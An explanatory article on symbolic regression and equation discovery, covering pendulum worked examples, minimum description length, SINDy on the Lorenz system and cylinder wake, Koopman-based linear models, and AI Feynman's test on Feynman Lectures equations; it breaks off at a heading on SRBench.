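# Symbolic regression and equation discovery as routes to human-legible scientific theories

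## What symbolic regression is and how its results are judged

Symbolic regression is a branch of machine learning that takes a table of measurements and searches for a formula relating one column to the others, such as the period of a pendulum in terms of its length. Most machine learning instead returns a black-box model, such as a large neural network, whose inner workings nobody can read as a theory. Equation discovery is the broader task, which also covers differential equations and short programs.

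Scientists were finding formulas to fit data long before computers. Kepler searched thirty years of Tycho Brahe's observations and found that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its orbital radius. Planck's radiation law began as a formula that fitted the data, before anyone had derived it. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (2023), which describes the open-source search package PySR, opens with both examples.

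Ordinary regression starts later in the process. The analyst picks a form, say T = a + bL, and the computer tunes a and b. If the form is wrong, no amount of tuning will repair it. Symbolic regression puts the form itself into the search. According to Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, this takes a source of confirmation bias away from the user, at the price of a much harder search: there is no gradual path from a plus sign to a square root, so the usual method of following a slope downhill to a better fit does not work on operators. In the notation of *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026), simplified to a single output, the task is to find

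$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda\, C(f)$$

Here F is the set of all expressions that the allowed symbols can form, the sum is the error on the N data points, C(f) is the complexity of the formula, and λ sets how much extra error to accept for a simpler formula.

Symbolic regression programs usually measure a formula's complexity by counting the nodes in its expression tree, a diagram of its operators, variables and constants. In the tree for 2.0 × √L, the multiplication sign sits at the top, with one branch to the constant 2.0 and another to the square root, which has L beneath it. That makes four nodes, so the complexity is 4. The count depends on which operators the user allows. If the square root is not allowed, the same law becomes 2.0 × L^0.5 and has five nodes, as many as a straight line. Some programs instead measure the depth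 of the tree or how strongly the function curves, and Desmond calls the choice of measure largely arbitrary.

### A pendulum, worked through

Four pendulums with lengths of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 metres have periods of about 1.00, 1.42, 2.01 and 2.84 seconds. The accepted law for small swings is T = 2π√(L/g), or 2.006√L when g = 9.81. Suppose a search has produced the five candidates below, each with its constants fitted to the data. The error is the root mean square difference between the predicted and measured periods.

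| Formula (T in seconds, L in metres) | Complexity | Error (s) | Predicted period at 4 m (s) | On the Pareto front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.82 | 1 | 0.69 | 1.8 | yes |
| 1.63 L | 3 | 0.51 | 6.5 | no |
| L + 0.88 | 3 | 0.096 | 4.9 | yes |
| 2.008 √L | 4 | 0.002 | 4.0 | yes |
| cubic polynomial through all four points | 13 | 0 | 8.3 | yes |

The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both error and complexity. The formula 1.63 L drops out because L + 0.88 is just as short and fits five times better. The other four all stay, including the cubic, since nothing else reaches zero error. (A cubic can pass exactly through any four points at different lengths, so its perfect fit is no evidence for it at all.)

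The front alone therefore does not determine which formula is best. A common rule is to look for the cliff, the point where one more node greatly reduces the error. Here the error falls more than fortyfold between three nodes and four, and adding nine more nodes reduces it almost no further. Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, found such a cliff in motion-tracking data from a real double pendulum, and report that in all their experiments the formula at the cliff was an exact theoretical law. Desmond prefers minimum description length, which relies less on judgment by eye. This rule adds up the information needed to send someone the formula, its constants and the leftover errors, from which they could reconstruct the data. Specifying a tree of k nodes drawn from n distinct symbols takes k log n nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The rule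 selects the candidate with the shortest total message.

A formula that fits the data well may still predict badly outside the fitted range, and one that does both well may still not be the true formula. The cubic has the best fit in the table and the worst prediction at 4 metres, where the real period is 4.01 seconds. The strictest standard is symbolic recovery, which means finding the true formula up to algebraic rearrangement, so 6.28√(L/9.81) counts as the same answer as 2.006√L. Recovery can be scored only when the true formula is already known. SRBench, a standard benchmark in the field, contains 130 problems with a known true formula and 122 without one, and *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025) used only the 130 because it was measuring recovery. It also had to recount complexity as the number of nodes in the simplified formula, because SRBench lets each program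 supply its own measure and those measures are not comparable.

### When a wrong formula fits as well

Data from a narrower range of lengths can favour the wrong formula. Pendulums of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres have periods, to the nearest hundredth, of 1.90, 2.01, 2.10 and 2.20 seconds. The square-root law misses these by 0.003 seconds on average, and the formula T = L + 1.00 misses them by 0.004. Both errors are within the rounding of the stopwatch, and the wrong formula is one node shorter. Minimum description length also favours the wrong formula. If the timing error is 0.005 seconds, the message for L + 1.00 is about 2.4 nats shorter, which amounts to odds of 11 to 1 in its favour. On the original four lengths, the same calculation favours the square-root law by more than 700 nats.

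Noise causes a similar problem. Suppose an imprecise timer reads 1.10, 1.38, 1.90 and 2.90 seconds for the original lengths, with no reading more than 0.11 seconds off. Then L + 0.88 misses by an average of 0.02 seconds and the square root by 0.08. This takes an unlucky set of errors, but such sets are not rare with only four data points.

The error limit that the user picks largely determines which law symbolic regression returns. Austel, Dash and colleagues (2017), in *Globally Optimal Symbolic Regression*, used video of ten real pendulums with lengths between 0.28 and 0.307 metres. They searched for a formula for the time of a pendulum's j-th pass through the midpoint, which should be proportional to j√L, where L is the length. Their solver returns the shortest formula within a set error and proves that none shorter exists, so a faulty search cannot explain the differences in its results.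 With an error limit of 1%, it returned the square-root law for all four samples of the data, though with a stray constant added in one. At 5%, it returned a constant times j for all four, leaving out length entirely. At 0.5%, it returned contorted expressions for two of the four because it had fitted the measurement errors.

Schmidt and Lipson saw the same dependence on range. From low-energy swings of the double pendulum, their program found small-angle approximations. From chaotic high-energy data, it found conservation of angular momentum, which holds only approximately, when gravity has little effect. The program needed both kinds of data to find the exact energy law.

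How much noise is too much has a partial answer. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, generated data from known formulas, added noise, and checked whether the true formula still had the shortest description. Below a certain noise level it always did. Above it, other formulas described the data more economically, and no method can then pick out the true one from the data alone. For a hundred points or more, they put the threshold at roughly

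$$s^{\times} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\langle \delta^2 \rangle\, N}{2\Delta + (k-1)\log N}}$$

where N is the number of points, ⟨δ²⟩ the variance of the true function over the observed range, k its number of constants, and Δ how much longer it takes to write down than a trivial formula such as a constant. It is an upper bound, so the truth can be lost sooner. More data raises the threshold and a more complicated law lowers it. The range enters through the variance: cutting the pendulums to between 0.9 and 1.2 metres shrinks the spread of periods from 0.69 to 0.11 seconds, and for the same number of points the tolerable noise shrinks with it, about sixfold.

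They also found that, well above the threshold, the selected formulas were wrong but still predicted new data as well as the noise allowed. So when data are noisy, accurate predictions on held-out points are weak evidence that the correct formula has been recovered. The new data came from the same range as the old, so this result doesn't show how well the formulas would predict outside that range, such as for a four-metre pendulum.

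### Why the search is hard

The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. In *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022) tried to list every formula in one variable that uses free constants, the four arithmetic operations, reciprocals and powers. Up to ten nodes, they found 5.2 million valid trees, which reduce to 134,234 distinct formulas. Fitting them all is feasible, and Desmond estimates that a full run takes around 200 processor-hours. But computing time grows so steeply with length that much more computing power would add about one node. The longest formula in a well-known set of physics equations has 40 nodes, and *NestyNet III* gives about 1.4 × 10^32 ways to label that one tree with its shape already fixed.

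Symbolic regression probably has no efficient algorithm that always finds the best formula. Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, proved that the problem belongs to a class for which no one has an efficient general algorithm and most computer scientists expect none. The proof turns a known hard puzzle into a regression problem. The puzzle asks whether some whole numbers, say 6, 10 and 15, can add up to a target, say 31, with repeats allowed. The matching regression problem has a single row of data, with inputs 6, 10 and 15 and output 31, and allows only addition. A formula with zero error exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Here x₁ + x₂ + x₃ works, but no formula would work for a target of 29. An algorithm that always found the best formula quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

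*Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) argues that sums like these are too simple to represent expressions such as sin(x² + 2x³), and offers a second proof meant to cover them. The first proof still holds, because the list of allowed operators is part of the problem and some lists already make it hard. Both results concern the worst case, so neither shows that the formulas scientists look for are among the hard cases.

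Most programs search without a guarantee of finding the best formula, and the oldest popular method is genetic programming. The program starts with a population of random trees, scores each on the data and discards the worst. It then makes new trees from the survivors by mutation, which changes a node or a branch, and recombination, which swaps branches between two parents. For example, given 2 × L and L + √L, recombination can replace the L in the first parent with the √L branch from the second, producing 2 × √L. The program repeats these steps until the fit is good enough or time runs out. PySR and Operon both work this way.

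The weakness of non-exhaustive search is that nobody can tell what it has missed. Desmond ran five established programs and his group's exhaustive search on 100,000 noise-free points from a single-variable function. The exhaustive search found the standard bell curve as a seven-node expression. Operon found the same curve in a longer, eleven-node form, and the other four programs, including PySR, returned only approximations. This is one data set, chosen by the exhaustive method's developers, and its formula was short enough for that method to reach, but the problem was also about as easy as test problems get.

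### From BACON to language models

Programs for finding laws are older than genetic programming. Pat Langley wrote BACON in the late 1970s, and *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* (Langley, 1979) reports that it rediscovered versions of Kepler's third law, Ohm's law and Galileo's pendulum law. *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery* (Langley and Zytkow, 1988) describes its rules: if two quantities rise together, look at their ratio; if one falls as the other rises, look at their product; if something stays constant, propose a law. In the pendulum data above, period and length rise together, so BACON forms T/L. That ratio falls as T rises, so BACON multiplies the two and gets T²/L, which is nearly constant at 4.00, 4.03, 4.04 and 4.03. Around 1990, John Koza's genetic programming replaced such rules with random variation, and Schmidt and Lipson's 2009 work, which became the program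 Eureqa, made the approach widely known. Since the mid-2010s the field has expanded to include sparse methods such as SINDy that pick a few terms from a fixed list, neural networks that guide the search or write formulas directly, and language models that propose equations.

Schmidt and Lipson said their program found its laws "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry." Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, dispute this. They show that the published score for systems with more than two variables is the same for every formula, so it cannot have guided the search. The most likely corrected version rewards formulas that satisfy a consequence of Hamilton's equations or of Newton's second law. *Science* rejected their comment, but the algebra is short and easy to follow. The energy laws were real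 results, but the claim that the program used no prior knowledge looks wrong. Schmidt and Lipson themselves say that the choice of variables steers the program towards one type of law or another, and that a person made the final choice from a list of about ten equations.

### What a formula offers that a black box does not

A physicist can dismiss T = L + 1.00 in a few seconds because it gives a pendulum of zero length a period of one second. The formula shows its behaviour at every length at once, whereas a neural network has to be tested one length at a time, and someone has to think of testing zero. Bartlett and colleagues note that how a formula extrapolates is clear, though not necessarily accurate. It is also clear only if the formula is short, and Xia and Zhang (2026) write in *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws* that the usual one-step search often returns lengthy,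 physically meaningless expressions for real physical systems.

The claim for symbolic regression is that a machine can find a formula accurate enough to be useful and short enough for scientists to read, so that they can check it against known laws and catch its mistakes before relying on it. This is easy to believe for a pendulum but much less obvious for a galaxy, a living cell or a cloud, where the data are noisy and cover only the conditions that nature provides, and where there may be no short formula to find.

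## SINDy: the Lorenz equations and the wake behind a cylinder

SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, finds differential equations from measurements taken over time. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz introduced the method in *Discovering governing equations from data* (2015), and a journal version followed in 2016. SINDy avoids searching over expression trees by having the user list every permitted term in advance.

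A differential equation gives the rate at which something changes in terms of its present value. Suppose a patient's blood contains x milligrams of a drug per litre, and x changes according to dx/dt = −0.5x, with time in hours. At 4 milligrams per litre the level is falling by 2 an hour, and at 1 it is falling by 0.5 an hour. Given the starting level, anyone can use the equation to calculate the whole curve. Brunton and colleagues illustrate the value of such equations with the step from Kepler to Newton. Kepler's ellipses describe the paths that planets already follow, while Newton's equations also predict how a body moves after something disturbs it, which is why engineers could use them to land a spacecraft on the moon.

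### From measurements to an equation

The user puts the measurements into a matrix X, with one row for each moment and one column for each variable. A second matrix of the same shape, Ẋ, holds the rates of change, which the user usually has to estimate from the differences between successive readings. Then comes the candidate library Θ(X), the fixed list of terms from which the method may build an equation. Each of its columns holds one term, such as x or x², computed for every row of the data. The central equation is

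$$\dot{\mathbf{X}} = \Theta(\mathbf{X})\,\Xi$$

where Ξ is a matrix of unknown coefficients, with one column for each variable's equation. The terms can be as curved as the user likes, but each coefficient only multiplies a term, so ordinary least squares can find all of them in one step. What remains is to decide which coefficients should be zero. The method assumes that most of them should be, and "sparse" refers to this.

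Brunton and colleagues use sequential thresholded least squares, which fits all the coefficients, sets to zero any that are smaller than a cutoff λ, refits the rest, and repeats until nothing changes. Here is the procedure on the drug example, with the library 1, x and x² and each estimated rate off by 0.05.

| Drug level x | Estimated dx/dt | True dx/dt |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.95 | −2.0 |
| 3 | −1.55 | −1.5 |
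| 2 | −1.05 | −1.0 |
| 1 | −0.45 | −0.5 |

Fitting all three terms gives dx/dt = 0.25 − 0.75x + 0.05x². This equation matches all four estimated rates exactly, but it is wrong because it has the drug level rising at a rate of 0.25 when the blood contains no drug. With a cutoff of λ = 0.1, SINDy drops the x² term, whose coefficient is 0.05. Refitting the other two terms gives 0 − 0.50x, so the constant is now below the cutoff and is dropped too. Fitting x alone gives dx/dt = −0.50x, the true equation.

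The result depends on λ. At 0.04 the procedure removes nothing and the wrong equation remains. At 0.6 the first round leaves only x, the refit gives −0.50, and the next round deletes that too, leaving dx/dt = 0. Brunton and colleagues recommend testing several values on data held back from the fit and looking for the elbow in the curve of accuracy against number of terms, much like the cliff on the Pareto front. The effect of the cutoff also depends on the units. If the user records the drug in micrograms, the coefficient of x² shrinks a thousandfold and that of x stays the same, so changing units can delete a real term. Messenger and Bortz (2020) also point out in *Weak SINDy* that thresholding is less robust than other ways of enforcing sparsity. It provably converges, but only to a locally best set of terms.

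### The Lorenz equations

The Lorenz system is a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere, and a standard example of chaos:

$$\dot{x} = 10(y - x), \qquad \dot{y} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \dot{z} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

Brunton and colleagues simulated the Lorenz equations for 100 time units in steps of 0.001, which gives about 100,000 rows of data. Their library held 56 terms, covering every product of x, y and z up to fifth order. With three equations, that makes 168 coefficients, seven of which should be nonzero. They added random noise to the rates of change, at levels from 0.0001 to 10.

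At noise level 1, the method kept the right seven terms and set the other 161 to zero. The equation for x came out as −9.9996x + 9.9998y, and the 28 in the equation for y came out as 27.998. The paper reports coefficients within 0.03% of the true values across the experiment. With enough noise, the method starts to pick the wrong terms before the coefficients of the right terms become very inaccurate.

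Even such small errors spoil a long forecast. In a chaotic system, trajectories diverge exponentially if their starting points or the coefficients of their equations differ even slightly, so the recovered equations soon put the system in a different place from the real ones. But over 250 time units the recovered system still traces the same butterfly-shaped region, known as the attractor, as the true system. Brunton and colleagues argue that matching the attractor is the right test for a chaotic system. That seems fair, since no model with even slightly wrong coefficients could predict the system's exact path for long.

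The experiment was also easy because the readings of x, y and z were themselves clean, the samples were very closely spaced in time, and the library contained all seven true terms from the start.

### The wake behind a cylinder

The second test was harder. When a fluid flows past a round post fast enough, the wake starts to swing from side to side and sheds a regular trail of vortices. In 1971 theorists proposed that turbulence might come from a series of such transitions, in which a steady flow gives way to a regular oscillation (a Hopf bifurcation). It took about 15 years to find the first one in a fluid. That started a debate, because the standard equation for this kind of transition has cubic terms, while the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluids, have only quadratic ones. Bernd Noack and colleagues settled it in 2003, after about 15 more years, with a model of three variables:

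$$\dot{x} = \mu x - \omega y + Axz, \qquad \dot{y} = \omega x + \mu y + Ayz, \qquad \dot{z} = -\kappa\,(z - x^2 - y^2)$$

Here x and y track the oscillation and z tracks the slower change in the average flow. If κ is large, z settles almost at once to x² + y². The term Axz then becomes Ax(x² + y²), which is cubic, although every term in the model is at most quadratic.

Brunton and colleagues simulated the flow and recorded 292,500 numbers for each snapshot. A library for that many variables would need about 43 billion quadratic terms, so they first compressed the data with proper orthogonal decomposition, a standard technique that finds the fixed flow patterns that carry the most energy. Each snapshot is then roughly a sum of these patterns in varying strengths. The team used the strengths of the two most energetic patterns as x and y. For z they used the strength of a third pattern, the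 shift mode, which connects the unstable steady flow to the average of the oscillating one.

Given these three variables and, again, a library of terms up to fifth order, the method returned equations with no terms higher than quadratic. The paper presents this as extracting the dynamics of a system that took experts nearly 30 years to resolve.

The comparison overstates SINDy's success, because the shift mode comes from the 2003 model. Much of the experts' work was finding out that a third variable was needed and which one it should be, and SINDy started with both. The recovered equations also have about twice as many terms as the nine in Noack's model. In his model, the xz term in the first equation and the yz term in the second share the coefficient A, but the recovered coefficients are 0.0002 and −0.0018, which don't even have the same sign. SINDy found the right kind of equation, but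 this falls short of symbolic recovery.

SINDy also needed data from runs in which the flow was still settling into its regular rhythm. When Brunton and colleagues left those runs out, the method returned the cubic equation in x and y, the wrong answer that had puzzled the experts. In the remaining data z always equals x² + y², so the cubic and quadratic versions fit equally well. On a new run that started with oscillations of twice the normal size, the quadratic model behaved roughly as it should but did not match the simulation closely. A looser cutoff gave almost perfect fits but added higher-order terms.

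### What has to be true for it to work

If the library lacks the true terms, SINDy returns the best substitute without warning. For a pendulum one metre long, angular speed changes at the rate −9.81 sin θ, where θ is the angle in radians. Given data from moderate swings and a library of powers of θ, SINDy would return something close to −9.81θ + 1.64θ³. This is accurate to within 0.1% at half a radian, but it gives about 20 when the pendulum is balanced upright, where the true rate is zero. Fractions such as x/(1 + x) cause the same problem, and *SINDy-PI* (Kaheman, Kutz and Brunton, 2020) extends the method to equations that contain them.

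Adding more terms to the library can make the result wrong. Brunton and colleagues recovered a simple linear system correctly with terms up to third order but got a wrong answer with terms up to fourth or fifth. This happens because different terms can have the same values along a single run. If x decays as e^(−0.1t) and y as e^(−0.2t), then y equals x² throughout, and the regression cannot distinguish them. Fasel, Kutz and colleagues (2022), in *Ensemble-SINDy*, call the choice of library crucial and advise starting with low-order polynomials and adding terms until a model is both sparse and accurate. This dependence on the library makes it hard to accept the 2015 paper's claim that the method needs no assumptions about the form of the equations.

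SINDy also needs the right variables. Suppose a user records the angle of a frictionless pendulum but not its speed. The pendulum passes each angle equally fast in both directions, so the angle alone cannot determine its rate of change. Over whole swings the opposite rates cancel, and SINDy returns dθ/dt = 0, which describes a pendulum that never moves. For flows like the cylinder wake, the variables are the strengths of flow patterns, and there is still no general rule for choosing the patterns. *Nonlinear Correlation of POD and DMD Modal Coefficients in Reduced-Order Modeling* recommends guessing a set of patterns, rebuilding the rest of the flow from it, and changing the guess until the error is small.

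Finally, the user must be able to estimate the rates of change, and calculating them from differences between readings magnifies noise. If two readings 0.01 seconds apart are each off by up to 0.01, their difference can be off by 0.02 and the estimated rate by 2. In another 2015 experiment, on noisy data from a Hopf bifurcation, the method found the right terms after smoothing, but the cubic coefficients were still almost 8% too small. If a system moves in discrete steps, the user can avoid the problem by fitting each state as a function of the previous one.

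### Repairs and what they cost

Messenger and Bortz get rid of the derivatives altogether. They multiply both sides of the equation dx/dt = f(x) by a smooth function φ that is zero at both ends of a time window, and then integrate over the window. Integration by parts moves the derivative from the data to φ:

$$-\int_a^b \phi'(t)\,x(t)\,dt = \int_a^b \phi(t)\,f(x(t))\,dt$$

The user chooses the test function φ, so its derivative is known exactly, and integration averages out much of the noise. With noise at 10% of the signal, this weak form found the correct terms for the Lorenz system and two standard oscillators, with coefficient errors below 1%.

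However, Messenger and Bortz set the cutoff for these tests at a quarter of the smallest true coefficient, which nobody would know for an unknown system. They say that choosing the cutoff was outside the scope of their study. *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy* (2026) describes a way to automate the choice by taking candidate cutoffs from the sizes of the current coefficients and scoring each resulting model. The weak form also needs frequent samples. When samples are sparse, the window has to be wide, and *Rapid Bayesian identification of sparse nonlinear dynamics from scarce and noisy data* (2024) shows that the integral then smooths away real features of the motion along with the noise.

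Fasel and colleagues run the method many times. Each run uses a random sample of the rows, drawn with replacement, so it contains about 63% of the original rows, some of them more than once. The share of runs in which a term survives is its inclusion probability, and they drop terms with low probabilities. These probabilities show how far each term depends on particular data points, which a single fit does not. On simulated data from five partial differential equations (equations for quantities that vary in space as well as time), the ensemble tolerated 2.3 times as much noise on average as the weak form alone. The ensemble takes seconds to run, while the Bayesian alternative they cite takes hours.

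They also tried it on 21 yearly counts of lynx and hare pelts from the Hudson Bay Company, and it recovered the Lotka–Volterra equations, the textbook model of predators and prey. This is impressive for so few data points, though they knew in advance which equations they were looking for. Running the method many times doesn't make up for a missing term or variable, and they say it works under the same conditions as ordinary SINDy. A variant that samples the library's terms instead of the rows can delete a real term if the user sets the probability cutoff badly.

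A missing variable is the hardest problem to fix. Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, used deep learning to look for the variables and a sparse equation in them at the same time. The equation may be short, but a neural network defines its variables, so a scientist cannot tell what the symbols stand for without working out what the network computes.

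### The Duke system

The same trade-off is sharper in a system that Duke University announced in December 2025, in *AI Learns to Build Simple Equations for Complex Systems* (2025). SINDy keeps the user's variables and looks for the equation's terms, while the Duke system requires a linear equation and looks for variables that satisfy it.

The idea comes from the mathematician Bernard Koopman, who showed in 1931 that nonlinear motion becomes linear in the right coordinates, though it may take infinitely many of them. For example, the system du/dt = −u and dv/dt = −v + u² is nonlinear because of the u². Adding a third variable, w = u², gives dw/dt = −2w and dv/dt = −v + w, and the system becomes linear.

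Moore, Mann and Chen (2024), in *Automated Global Analysis of Experimental Dynamics through Low-Dimensional Linear Embeddings*, train a neural network to find such variables. The network turns a short stretch of recent measurements into a few numbers, moves them forward in time with a linear equation, and turns the results back into predicted measurements. Training penalises prediction errors and any component that grows without limit. It also gradually lengthens the forecasts, which improved long-range accuracy nearly a hundredfold over training at a fixed length. The team tried different numbers of variables for each system and kept the smallest that did not noticeably hurt accuracy.

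| System | Original variables | Variables in the linear model | Earlier linear models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz-96 weather model, periodic version | 40 | 14 | not given |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model of a neuron | 4 | 3 | not given |
| Pendulum | 2 | 3 | not given |
| Van der Pol oscillator (an electrical circuit) | 2 | 3 | 20 to 100 |
| Duffing oscillator (a particle with two resting places) | 2 | 6 | 21 to 1,000 |

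The largest system in the 2024 preprint has 40 variables, although Duke's announcement describes the method as untangling "hundreds, if not thousands, of variables" into simpler rules. For the simplest systems, the resulting models have more variables than the originals. The large reductions are relative to earlier linear models of the same systems.

A linear model does make some things easy to read, because each component has a decay rate and a frequency that let a scientist see whether the system will settle and how fast. For the Duffing oscillator, one component divides the starting positions by where the particle comes to rest. The team also tested for stability by checking that the decaying components shrink along recorded runs. The paper refers to global stability, but this test is good evidence only about similar runs and does not prove stability from every starting point.

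The scientist cannot interpret the variables in the smaller model. In the Hodgkin–Huxley model, one variable is the voltage across the cell membrane and the other three describe how far its ion channels have opened or closed. Moore and colleagues take their smaller model as a sign that these four variables are partly redundant. They may be right, but their own three variables have no names, and an electrode cannot measure them.

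Moore and colleagues say that chaotic systems are difficult for any linear model with a finite number of variables. For a real double pendulum, adding variables to the model did little to reduce the prediction error. The Lorenz system is also chaotic, but its nonlinear equations need only seven terms in the original variables.

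## AI Feynman: one hundred physics equations from tables of numbers

A SINDy user has to list every permitted term in advance. AI Feynman, a program built by the MIT physicists Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark, searches over whole formulas instead. They made the search manageable by assuming that the answer has properties common in physics. According to *AI Feynman* (2019), published in *Science Advances* in 2020, physics formulas tend to have consistent units, smooth curves, symmetries and parts that are simple polynomials, and they tend to split into pieces that share no variables. A formula picked at random would have almost none of these properties, and nobody fully understands why physics formulas have so many of them.

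### From nine variables to one

Newton's law of gravitation has the most variables of any equation in their test. The program receives a table with a column for the force F and nine columns of inputs, which are the constant G, two masses and the three coordinates of each body. It has to find

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{\Delta x^2 + \Delta y^2 + \Delta z^2}$$

where Δx = x₂ − x₁ is the gap between the two bodies along the first axis, and Δy and Δz are the gaps along the other two.

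The first step is dimensional analysis. The program writes the units of each variable as a list of whole-number powers and solves for a combination of inputs that has the units of force, here Gm₁²/x₁². It divides F by this combination and replaces the inputs with ratios that have no units: a = m₂/m₁, b = x₂/x₁, c = y₂/x₁, d = y₁/x₁, e = z₂/x₁ and f = z₁/x₁. The nine inputs involve metres, seconds and kilograms, and each of these three units removes one variable. The remaining problem has six:

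$$\frac{F x_1^2}{G m_1^2} = \frac{a}{(b-1)^2 + (c-d)^2 + (e-f)^2}$$

Next the program tries to fit a polynomial of up to fourth degree, which fails here because the formula is a fraction. Then it tests every string of symbols by brute force, in order of length. That fails too, because the formula is about 23 symbols long in the program's notation. Udrescu and Tegmark estimate that even a 16-symbol formula in two variables would take two years to find this way.

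The program then trains a neural network on the table so that it can estimate the output at any point within the range of the data. To test whether c and d matter only through their difference, it adds the same amount to both and checks whether the output changes. It needs the network for this because the table almost never contains two rows that differ in exactly this way. If the change is smaller than seven times the network's typical error, the program replaces c and d with the single variable g = c − d. It replaces e and f with h = e − f in the same way.

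The program then tests whether the function is a product of two parts with no variables in common. If it is, the function's values at three corners of a rectangle determine its value at the fourth. For example, xy² equals 1 at (1, 1), 3 at (3, 1) and 4 at (1, 2), so its value at (3, 2) should be 3 × 4 / 1 = 12, which is correct. For x + y², the same calculation gives 10, but the true value is 7, so that function does not split into a product.

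| Step | What the program finds | Variables left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 9 |
| Dimensional analysis | only ratios without units matter | 6 |
| First symmetry | c and d enter only as g = c − d | 5 |
| Second symmetry | e and f enter only as h = e − f | 4 |
| Separability | a function of a times a function of b, g and h | 1 and 3 |
| Polynomial fit | the first function is a | 3 |
| Polynomial fit to the reciprocal | the second is 1/(b² − 2b + 1 + g² + h²) | 0 |

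Each time the program reduces the problem to a smaller one, it starts again from its first step. The last two steps are polynomial fits, which failed on the full problem but now succeed immediately. Taking the reciprocal is one of several simple transformations that the program tries. Reversing the substitutions gives Newton's law. The run took about 100 minutes and needed a million rows of data, whereas most equations in the test needed ten rows.

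### The test on 100 equations

Udrescu and Tegmark took 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, a three-volume university course. They favoured the most complicated ones and left out any with derivatives or integrals. For each equation they drew random inputs, usually between 1 and 5, and calculated the output. They counted an equation as solved only if the program's formula minus the true one simplified to exactly zero. They compared AI Feynman with Eureqa, by then a commercial program, and allowed two hours of processor time per equation.

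| Test set | AI Feynman | Eureqa |
|---|---|---|
| 100 equations from the Feynman Lectures | 100% | 71% |
| 20 harder equations from other physics books | 90% | 15% |
| Formulas from an earlier, non-physics test set | 67% | 49% |

(The paper's conclusions give 68% for Eureqa on the first set, without explaining the difference.)

The program's perfect score on the hundred equations is weaker evidence than its 90% (18 out of 20) on the harder set. Udrescu and Tegmark had adjusted the program to do well on the hundred, which they say should count as its training set, and they picked the harder equations only after fixing all the settings. They suggest that Eureqa did so badly on the harder set because it uses genetic programming, which improves a formula by small steps. If the answer is a ratio of two complicated parts, neither part fits the data by itself, so the search discards each one before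 it can combine them.

One of the two failures was the formula for the power that two orbiting bodies radiate as gravitational waves. The formula splits into two factors, but a fifth power in the denominator made the outputs vary so widely that the network was too inaccurate to reveal the split. The other was an equation from electrostatics that contained 4π in the units Udrescu and Tegmark used. Writing 4π takes seven symbols, and they estimate that brute force would have needed a hundred times the age of the universe to find the equation. They expect the program would have found it quickly with different units and a symbol for squaring.

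Most formulas in the third set are arbitrary combinations of functions. They have few of the symmetries the network could find, and AI Feynman's lead over Eureqa is much smaller there.

### What AI Feynman 2.0 changed

The first version needed clean data. It accepted or rejected formulas by comparing their errors with preset thresholds, so noise in the data or in the network could make it reject the right formula. It still recovered most equations with noise at 0.01% of the typical output, and almost half with noise at 1%.

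*AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) replaced the thresholds with a Pareto front that the program maintains at every stage, including for the pieces of a split problem. It measures complexity in bits. The formula mv²/2 uses six symbols of four kinds, which takes 12 bits, and the number 2 adds 1.6. On data for the kinetic energy of a moving body, the front contained four formulas, two of which stood out as corners: mv²/2 and Einstein's relativistic formula. Both are useful, since mv²/2 is almost exact at everyday speeds but about 19% too low at half the speed of light.

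The new version also finds more kinds of structure. The first version could only detect that two variables enter as a sum, difference, product or ratio. The new one uses the network's gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each input. In z·sin(x² + y²), the rates for x and y are in the ratio x to y. Because this ratio doesn't depend on z, the program can detect that x and y enter through a single combination before it identifies that combination as x² + y².

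With noise of 0.1, the new version of AI Feynman solved 73 of the 100 equations. The first version had solved none at that level and only 39 with noise of 0.01. On a dozen new equations with hidden structure, the new version solved all 12 and the old one solved 5. The new version also solved 4 of the 17 equations that the old one had failed to solve. Some of the remaining failures had mundane causes. For example, one formula contained tanh, which was missing from the list of allowed symbols, and the program could not build it from other functions in the minute it had.

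Udrescu and colleagues argue that noise makes the program miss formulas rather than invent false ones, because noise hides the symmetries it relies on. They are probably right that noise doesn't make it invent overly complicated formulas. But noise also makes overly simple formulas harder to reject, as the pendulum data showed, and they report that with enough noise, the true formula is no more accurate than simpler approximations.

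### What the hundred equations show

The test measures how well a program searches for a formula, because the data came from formulas and a short, exact answer always existed. The columns of each table were the variables in that answer. In the gravitation table, G has its own column and takes a different value in every row, so the program has data on how the force changes with G, which no astronomer has. Yoshitomo Matsubara and colleagues later rebuilt the set with realistic values. In their version of a formula for gravitational energy, G is fixed at 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ and the program has to find that number. Some of their tables also contain columns that the formula does not use.

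Data from real problems, like the cylinder wake, seldom come in the right variables, and Udrescu and colleagues acknowledge that discovery from raw data usually requires finding good variables first. Udrescu and Tegmark end the 2019 paper by looking forward to the day when a computer discovers a useful and unknown physics formula through symbolic regression, but they do not claim that their own program has done so.

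### SRBench, an independent test

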